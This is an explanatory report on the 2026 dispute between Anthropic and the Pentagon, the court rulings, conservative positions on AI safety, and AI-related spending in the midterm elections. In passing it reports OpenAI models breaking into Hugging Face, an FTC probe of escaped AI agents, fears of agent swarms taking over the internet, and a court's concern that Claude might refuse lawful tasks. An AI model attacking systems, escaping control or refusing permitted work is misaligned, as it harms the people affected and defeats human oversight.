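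Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. Trump responded on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, by calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and telling every federal agency to stop using its technology. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a copy of a March court order, shows that Trump's ban would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth announced that military contractors must end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, so a contractor could not even use Claude to answer customers' questions. His department then formally labeled the company a supply chain risk, a term meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government.

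In the post announcing his measures that day, Hegseth brought effective altruism into the dispute by accusing Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. The two limits have little to do with effective altruism, whose members disagree about defense policy and seldom campaign on surveillance.

Emil Michael wrote the Pentagon memo that justified the label. He cited as reasons Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might switch off its software.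 Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on March 9, because the government had used two laws to exclude it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and wrote that they seemed "designed to punish Anthropic". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that Michael called her decision "a disgrace". In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other law, partly because it did not want to interfere with the military's choice of technology during a war.

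In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the military installed it. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. The only reason it gave that applied to Anthropic alone was that it could not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that just after the ban, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that they were "very close".

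The Pentagon can still stop buying from Anthropic if it does so lawfully, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, points out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin had underestimated the Pentagon's problem. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

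On September 25, the Washington court agreed with the Pentagon, two to one, under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He thought it reasonable to fear that a future Claude would refuse some lawful task, because the military needs new versions and Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains one.

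Every AI company retrains its models, so this reasoning would allow the Pentagon to exclude any of them. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the supplier, might be enough to justify exclusion, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, not "honest and upfront" limits on how a customer may use a product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to obey the secretary or be labeled a threat.

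The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas found that they acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because it favored AI regulation. Both findings have some support. Hegseth had offered to drop his threats if Anthropic signed, so the refusal probably triggered the punishment. But the refusal cannot explain why the arts endowment had to stop using Claude, and the company's public criticism probably made the punishment harsher.

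On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the president in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)).

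### The campaign of September 2026

Jacob Coxon turned the dispute with one company into a national argument about human extinction. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On resigning from Anthropic on September 8, Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

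Several current employees agreed in public (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence (Chen, 2026, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*). Coxon told CBS News that the development of AI did not look very different from *The Terminator* (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026). That comparison was well suited to people who dismiss AI risk as science fiction. The Pentagon had rejected the warning by September 10 (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

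On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic, and asked the government to relax antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, and that Musk agreed too.

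Trump's first response was fairly mild. On Sunday, September 13, he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. On Monday he posted that AI destroying humanity was a hoax and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also boasted that he had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

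The president also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His question undermines Sacks's claim that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it. If regulation would ruin the companies asking for it, as Trump thought, their request is evidence that they mean what they say.

According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with competition from open models. Anthropic would have been an odd organizer of such a campaign, since Coxon's warning was aimed at the company too. The suggestion also doesn't account for the AI employees' open letter of July.

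Pentagon officials blamed effective altruism. An account belonging to the department's chief technology officer, Michael, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". He had written the memo against Anthropic six months earlier, and he was now extending his case from one supplier to a whole movement.

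The charge of dystopianism has some basis. Many effective altruists think AI could end the human race, and people who believe that may support drastic measures. But some of the best-known people who share that fear, such as Hinton and Bengio, did not come from effective altruism. Forlini reports that critics see the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit wider public worry before it leads to laws. If so, the attacks had not worked by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

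### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism and to Biden

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites a *Time* investigation that reported deep ties between effective altruism and Anthropic's early employees and funders. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses invested about $500 million the next year, and FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the shares. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried are three of the four big donors on Weiss-Blatt's list. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

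Scribner notes that neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. That may describe how she thinks of herself, but it plays down how much the company owes to people in the movement. Anthropic also had a good reason to keep its distance after the FTX scandal. But early investors do not necessarily run a company, and Amazon and Google have since put far more money into Anthropic. Many effective altruists also think Anthropic should not be building such powerful models at all.

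Sacks has included former Biden officials in his "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Anthropic did hire some. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, both joined in 2025. That December, Chhabra testified to a Senate subcommittee as Anthropic's head of national security. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), was about how to stay ahead of China, which is also Sacks's stated goal. Two weeks before the ban, Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. The company was plainly trying to have friends in both parties, but appointing Liddell did not prevent the ban.

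### A doctrine, a company or a party?

Opposition to effective altruism does not seem to have been the administration's main motive, because officials did not call Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman an enemy of Americanism. OpenAI had taken money from Open Philanthropy and had directors with ties to the movement. In 2022 Musk recommended a book by William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, as "a close match for my philosophy", a warmer endorsement than Dario or Daniela Amodei has given. Musk has also warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction.

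The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, which OpenAI announced within hours of the ban on Anthropic, is an even closer comparison. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that the department agreed with these principles. But OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful" wording and relied largely on existing law to enforce the limits. The Pentagon could evidently tolerate a company with those principles as long as it did not claim a right to refuse. This fits Katsas's account of the motive better than Lin's, although OpenAI had also been much more polite.

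The September call for a slowdown suggests the same thing. Amodei, Altman and Musk took nearly the same position within a day or so, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Trump criticized the industry's leaders as a group but singled out Anthropic, accusing it of doing bad things. He had met Altman at a Republican convention in Dallas the week before.

Party loyalty explains some of this, but less than Krishnan's remarks suggest. Altman gave money to Democrats for years, then donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and appeared beside him at the White House the day after the ceremony to announce a huge data center project. The administration forgave Altman's Democratic past once he cooperated, but held Amodei's against him because he kept opposing the administration in public. Anthropic later spent money on candidates who favored AI regulation.

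The administration has not simply set out to destroy Anthropic. Officials wanted its models but did not want the company to set conditions. While defending the ban in court, the administration was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, and it accepted the company's signature on the September accord. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of escaped AI agents also covers OpenAI.

Anthropic's beliefs affected the outcome by making it harder for the company to give in. It told the court that dropping the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Michael was right to see conviction behind the refusal, but a person did not have to be an effective altruist to share it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers,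 Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

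## Who on the right sides with AI safety?

Besides the libertarians and Catholic theologians who supported Anthropic in court, others on the right have disagreed with the White House about AI. Hostility to AI safety is strongest among the investors around Trump and the officials they advise. Some leaders of the populist right want stricter rules on AI than many Democrats do. They worry mostly about jobs, children and corporate power, though a few also fear that AI will escape human control. Elon Musk shares that fear, even though he belongs to the tech right and builds some of the most powerful models.

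### Populists and religious conservatives

Steve Bannon is the best-known populist who shares the AI safety movement's main fear. He has called AI the most dangerous technology in history and complained that the government regulates nail salons more strictly than AI laboratories. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, organized the statement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. The preamble listed dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, so people could have signed for different reasons. Bannon also talks a great deal about jobs. In spring 2025 he warned that AI would destroy the entry-level office work people do in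 their twenties.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, puts work and human dignity first. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism conference in Washington, a yearly gathering of nationalist conservatives, that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" and that only humans should drive cars and trucks. He thinks a few rich companies are about to take away ordinary people's livelihoods while calling it progress.

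Hawley's legislation is closer to AI safety than his speech was. Later that month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. The department would test for loss of control as well as misuse. It would also study ways for the government to manage superintelligence, including nationalization. Sacks later blamed the prospect of nationalization on frightened voters, but Hawley, a Republican, had already proposed studying it.

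Another speaker at the conference, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, had spent years around effective altruism and fears that superhuman AI will kill everyone. He presented that fear in terms a nationalist audience would like, describing the AI industry's leaders as secular, globalist transhumanists who planned mass unemployment followed by "UBI-based communism", in which a universal basic income would replace wages. Other complaints on the right that season concerned sexualized chatbots, the suppression of conservative opinions online and harm to Christian belief. An AI company could fix several of these problems without making its models easier to control.

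Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida both came to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, though they seldom talk about extinction. Blackburn has long campaigned for children's safety online and for Nashville's musicians, who do not want AI to copy their voices. She negotiated a shorter version of the ban, then decided that it protected neither children nor musicians and helped to defeat it. In December 2025, DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" that would give parents control over their children's use of chatbots and let local governments refuse data centers. He called federal preemption a subsidy to big technology companies. After the Senate voted against the ban, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" (The Markup, 2025).

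Some religious conservatives distinguish between useful AI and superhuman AI, as the AI safety movement does. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump, whom both had supported. They wanted the United States to lead in AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but opposed building autonomous machines that were smarter than people and that nobody knew how to control.

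Other traditionalists quarrel with the tech right over what a human being is. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed an alliance between technology and the family, arguing that technology could spread pro-family material online, make education cheaper and help people work from home. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, declared the alliance over after about a year. He thinks social conservatives gained very little from it, citing among other things wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling and a revival of eugenics in Silicon Valley.

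Ehrett calls the collapse inevitable because the two sides hold rival views of human personhood, and he thinks the push to accelerate AI made the conflict impossible to ignore. "Inevitable" may be too strong, since coalitions often survive deep disagreements when their members want different things from government. But the abortion and gambling examples have nothing to do with AI, which suggests that religious conservatives would have been unhappy with the tech right even without the push to accelerate AI.

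### Republican voters

In two 2025 surveys, Republican voters seemed closer to the populists than to Sacks. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among Republicans, 50% said they were more concerned, as did 51% of Democrats. Gallup had asked 3,128 adults that spring whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79% chose to keep the rules, as did 88% of Democrats.

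These answers are weak evidence that Republicans want what AI safety researchers want. Pew's question covered everything from deepfakes to unemployment, and Gallup's combined safety with data security, which almost everyone favors. The parties also differed over who should make the rules. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, probably because Trump had just taken office.

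All three surveys came before Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026. Voters often adopt their party leader's opinion on subjects they have not thought much about, so Republicans may have become less worried since. The Politico poll later that month found widespread fear that AI could destroy humanity, but its overall result does not show whether Trump had changed Republicans' minds.

### J.D. Vance

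Vance has tried to belong to both sides. In March 2025, a month after he mocked AI safety in Paris, he told a conference hosted by Andreessen Horowitz that he was "a proud member of both tribes", meaning the technology optimists and the populists. He argued that the two could agree because cheap foreign labor had hurt American workers more than new machines had. If companies could not import workers or move abroad, he said, they would have to invest in technology that made Americans more productive.

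This works for tools that help a person do a job, but much less well for AI that does the whole job. Bannon's office workers would lose their jobs to it even if the country admitted no immigrants.

Vance sounded less sure when Ross Douthat interviewed him that May. He was fairly relaxed about unemployment but worried that millions of teenagers were talking to chatbots that did not have their interests at heart. He also said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a race with China ends with AI beyond human control. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if things went badly wrong, Vance said he didn't know, citing China. He hoped Pope Leo would provide moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government was poorly equipped to provide.

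In office, Vance has mostly sided with the companies, and he has political reasons to keep the investors happy. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that promotes Trump's AI agenda, include executives from Sacks's investment firm and a consultant said to oversee Vance's relationships with donors. This is evidence that Vance and the group share backers. It doesn't show that his worry about teenagers is insincere, but he has been much vaguer about how he would help them than about how he would help the industry.

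### Elon Musk

Elon Musk was warning about AI years before most of Silicon Valley took the risk seriously. In 2014 he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to summoning a demon. In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, about six times what Thiel's foundation gave MIRI over a decade. He then helped found OpenAI, partly because he did not trust Google to control the technology alone. Unlike Thiel, he never decided the worry was a mistake, and he has often put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

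Musk supported SB 1047 in that spirit. He described it as a "tough call" that would upset some people, and said he had favored regulating AI for more than twenty years, as governments regulate any product that could endanger the public. Astral Codex Ten noted that his company xAI supported the bill too. The bill would have applied to xAI's models, and supporting it risked annoying his new allies around Trump. Both facts weaken the cynical explanation that he wanted to slow down rivals who were ahead of him.

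Musk's reasons for building AI himself are harder to defend. He set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause. One of his arguments is that other people will build superhuman AI anyway, so people who worry about it should take part. Many people at Anthropic believe much the same about their own company. But everyone could accept this argument and join a race that none of them wants.

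Musk also argues that an AI designed to seek the truth would be safe. He thinks it would be curious about the universe and would preserve humanity because people are more interesting than empty planets. But an AI could find people interesting and still treat them badly, just as a biologist can find fruit flies fascinating and still breed them in jars. It might also learn enough about people to satisfy its curiosity and move on to something else. And engineers would first have to know how to make an AI seek the truth, which is a version of the alignment problem that Musk hoped to avoid.

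xAI's safety record is also worse than Musk's warnings would suggest. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Days later the company released a stronger model without the usual report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic openly criticized xAI, and the report appeared the following month. xAI did sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI that summer, but refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. Musk evidently distinguishes rules against catastrophe from other rules, which few others on the tech right do.

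In September 2026 he joined Amodei and Altman in calling for slower development. Stanciuc points out that their three companies build most of the advanced models the United States is using to race China, so Trump was rejecting the advice of the people he was counting on to win that race.

Yet Musk's political money went to other causes. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a Platformer column, he spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 elections and got almost nothing in return. Funds favoring AI regulation spent roughly a tenth as much on candidates. When Democrats won, he remarked that "data centers in space" were looking appealing. Musk sincerely believes AI is dangerous, but that belief has not determined which party he supports or stopped him from building more computing power.

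### How far could an alliance go?

People in AI safety have argued about whether to work with the populist right. Those in favor say the movement should accept anyone who wants to stop the development of superhuman AI as an ally, whatever their reasons or other views. Conservatives held power in Washington when the argument began, so winning over a few Republican senators could do more than winning over many Democrats.

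Skeptics think the agreement is shallow. A nationalist who wants to keep AI out of trucks and classrooms may have no interest in technical research on controlling it. Many AI safety advocates want a deal with China that would let inspectors check data centers, while some of their new allies on the right want the United States to leave the United Nations. Skeptics also expect Trump loyalists to drop the issue once he tells them to.

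The record so far suggests such an alliance is good at blocking policies. Both camps opposed the ban on state AI laws, for overlapping reasons, and they won. Cooperating on a treaty would be much harder, though Hawley's bill shows at least one populist senator is willing to go beyond protecting jobs and children.

AI safety advocates also disagree about their aims. *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop making models more capable or to keep the most responsible developers ahead. The choice affects possible allies. Bannon can support a halt, but keeping a responsible developer ahead would probably mean helping Anthropic, which Trump calls a radical left company.

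Basu reported that by September 2026, people inside AI companies feared that warnings about catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to Trump. Climate change is a precedent. Once people's views on a danger signal party loyalty, new evidence changes fewer minds, and each new government can undo the last one's policy.

### Rival election funds

The pro-industry investors organized first. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

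People who favored stronger rules answered with Public First, which copied its rival by having one fund for each party. Former congressmen Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Chris Stewart of Utah led the Democratic and Republican funds, respectively. Public First's nonprofit arm said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that can pay its other costs with Anthropic's money has more of its own left for campaigns.

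Both networks supported candidates of both parties, but by July Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans, according to a tracker run by Citation Needed. Nearly all of the $8 million went into a single primary.

The primary was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The investors had made an example of Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

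Carson said he would welcome another fight like it because it had made AI safety an important issue for voters. In the same article, which the advocacy group Encode carries on its website, Adam Kovacevich of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Kovacevich was right about the result. But Leading the Future became much more cautious afterward and received no new donations between July and September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

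*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by November 6, the pro-industry funds had spent $27.9 million on candidates and the funds favoring regulation had spent $44.4 million. Another tracker put the total at $79 million rather than $72.3 million because the two do not count exactly the same groups. Either way, the side that wanted more regulation spent more, which few people expected when Leading the Future appeared.

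Some of the $44.4 million came from groups that are closer to left-wing populism than to AI safety. Gage separates the two because the populists campaign mainly against data centers, job losses and the power of technology companies. Two of these groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed a total of eleven candidates, all of whom lost.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. The results and dollar amounts in the table come from Stan and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which tracks spending by both industries. Stan and White give different amounts for South Carolina.

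| Race | Pro-industry money | Pro-regulation money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | None listed | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | None listed | Collins lost |
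| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

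The pro-industry funds did badly in the races they most needed to win. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", making the industry's support part of her case against Graham. But the AI money probably decided few of these races. Republicans had a terrible year generally, and most of those backed by either side's AI money lost. Public First's choice in Alabama lost even though the district had been redrawn to help his party.

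Voters judged data centers more directly, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by Gage's count. These votes were more about electricity bills, water and land than about superintelligence. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided most people's votes for Congress.

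The campaign made AI more partisan, as people at the AI labs had feared. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads attacking technology companies, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wanted Democrats to keep running the ads, so it had reason to make the change look dramatic. Most of the ads linked the industry to high prices or corruption in Trump's Washington, and only some warned about the dangers of AI itself.

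The election result helps AI safety groups in the short run. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law on the most powerful models early in 2027, and thinks Trump might even sign it. Irwin and colleagues are less confident that Democrats will stay united, because those who won range from moderates in conservative states to people who want to stop building data centers. On election night Hashim thought Democrats might win 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would then have to vote for an AI safety law, and Hawley has already written one.

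## What is the claim that AI safety and the far right are one bloc?

Some of the tech right's harshest critics on the left also oppose the AI safety movement, because they think the two are branches of one movement. In their view, rationalists who fear superhuman AI and investors who want it built quickly have the same intellectual ancestors, the same hopes and many of the same rich friends. Some critics also include the neoreactionaries, who want to replace democracy, and call the whole movement fascist.

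The claim that AI safety and the far right are one bloc can mean that they are related, even if they are rivals, or that they are working toward the same political end. The two meanings need different evidence, and the critics do not always say which they intend.

### The seven ideologies

The best-known version comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. In late 2022 they began writing a paper about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. Their drafts kept stopping to list all the movements to which one person belonged, so Torres coined an acronym, TESCREAL, for seven of them:

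- Transhumanism, the wish to re-engineer human beings into something superior, or "posthuman".
- Extropianism, the first organized transhumanist movement, which Max More founded.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will soon cause changes too fast for people to follow.
- Cosmism, in the modern form promoted by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wants people to merge with machines and spread through space.
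- Rationalism, meaning the community around LessWrong.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to everyone who might live in the far future.

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres compared the seven ideologies to suburbs that have spread until nobody can see the borders between them.

In their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argued that the wish to build AGI grew out of British and American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability remain widespread among the people building it. They also accused the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalized people and centralize power. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety.

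Torres considers longtermism especially dangerous because of the numbers it uses. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 people living in computer simulations. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion (10^-18) would save 10^40 lives on average, far more than the 8 billion people alive today. Anyone who took this literally could justify almost any sacrifice of living people. Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers treat such results as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who work on AI risk usually think the danger is large and close. Someone who expects a serious chance of disaster within decades has reason to worry without counting future people.

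Torres has since argued that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up belong to rival schools of one tradition. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym? Read This*, Torres compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and argues that both men want superhuman AI to exist, want conscious successors of humanity to settle other star systems, and could accept the disappearance of biological humans. The only important difference, according to Torres, is that Yudkowsky wants to wait until engineers can give an AI human values, so that people like him can take part in the future it builds, while Verdon doesn't mind if AI replaces them.

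Torres calls the hostility between the two camps "the narcissism of small differences," Freud's phrase for how close neighbors exaggerate what divides them. But by Torres's own account, this difference determines whether the people alive when the machine arrives survive it. It looks small only to someone thinking about the very distant future, or to someone who considers such a machine a fantasy.

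### Who claims an alliance?

Gebru and Torres mostly claim that AI safety and the far right are related by origin, since their paper is about where the goal of building AGI came from. In a later, more political essay, Torres says that many TESCREALists would count as far-right and treats "Tech Right", a label used by the commentator Richard Hanania, as a synonym for TESCREAL. The terms aren't synonymous, because most effective altruists lean left. Torres replies that even those who vote for Democrats have little patience with "wokeness". That may be true of many of them, but disliking "wokeness" is very different from rejecting democracy or equal citizenship.

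In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, attacks Silicon Valley's belief that technology will bring immortality and endless growth. In an interview about the book, Hendrix's *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025), he said that this belief has a political project "baked into" it. He called the project libertarian because it would dismantle government, and authoritarian because it would replace democracy with a single leader. He said that leader would eventually be an AI, and that the heads of technology companies would rule until then.

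Becker also called Vance a disciple of Yarvin, but Becker's book spends only a couple of pages on Yarvin, as Karpf notes in *Book Review*. Henry Farrell, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, thought the ideology was as much a loose community as a doctrine. The book is therefore better evidence that the two groups are related than that they share the project Becker described in the interview.

Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, makes a stronger claim. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes a worldview that she and others call "technofascism". Its two main components are the "AI Cult", which is roughly what Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL, and the Dark Enlightenment, Land's name for neoreaction. She thinks billionaire believers are carrying out a coup from above and want to replace democracy with the rule of a few rich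 men. *Engineering Dystopia*, Let's Talk About Sects' introduction to a November 2026 interview with her, says she considers these beliefs central to a project to dismantle liberal democracy.

In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, the critical theorist Alberto Toscano (2026) groups Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with Musk, Andreessen and Thiel. He lists Musk's support for far-right parties in Europe, Andreessen's enthusiasm for Marinetti and Thiel's warnings about the Antichrist, then adds Amodei as part of the "putatively more liberal wing".

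These authors rely on five claims, about descent, premises, patrons, political aims and effects. Each could be true even if the others were false.

### Common descent

Much of the history is accurate. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil took part in the Extropian movement, and Yudkowsky later founded the rationalist community. Bostrom, another Extropian, helped found longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

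Torres is less convincing about effective altruism. Torres writes in the essay that it emerged from rationalism, but in a footnote that it came directly from transhumanism, because its co-founder Toby Ord had already defended transhumanism in an article with Bostrom. Effective altruism also grew out of an argument unrelated to posthumans, made by the philosopher Peter Singer in 1971, that people have as much duty to save a distant child as a nearby one. Ord's first organization asked its members to give a tenth of their income to charities that fight poverty.

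The claim links AI safety to eugenics through transhumanism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two authors, Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to change a population over generations by getting people with supposedly good traits to have more children and others to have fewer. The second grew from the 1970s around the idea that genetic engineering could alter people directly. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves, because he was both an early transhumanist and president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

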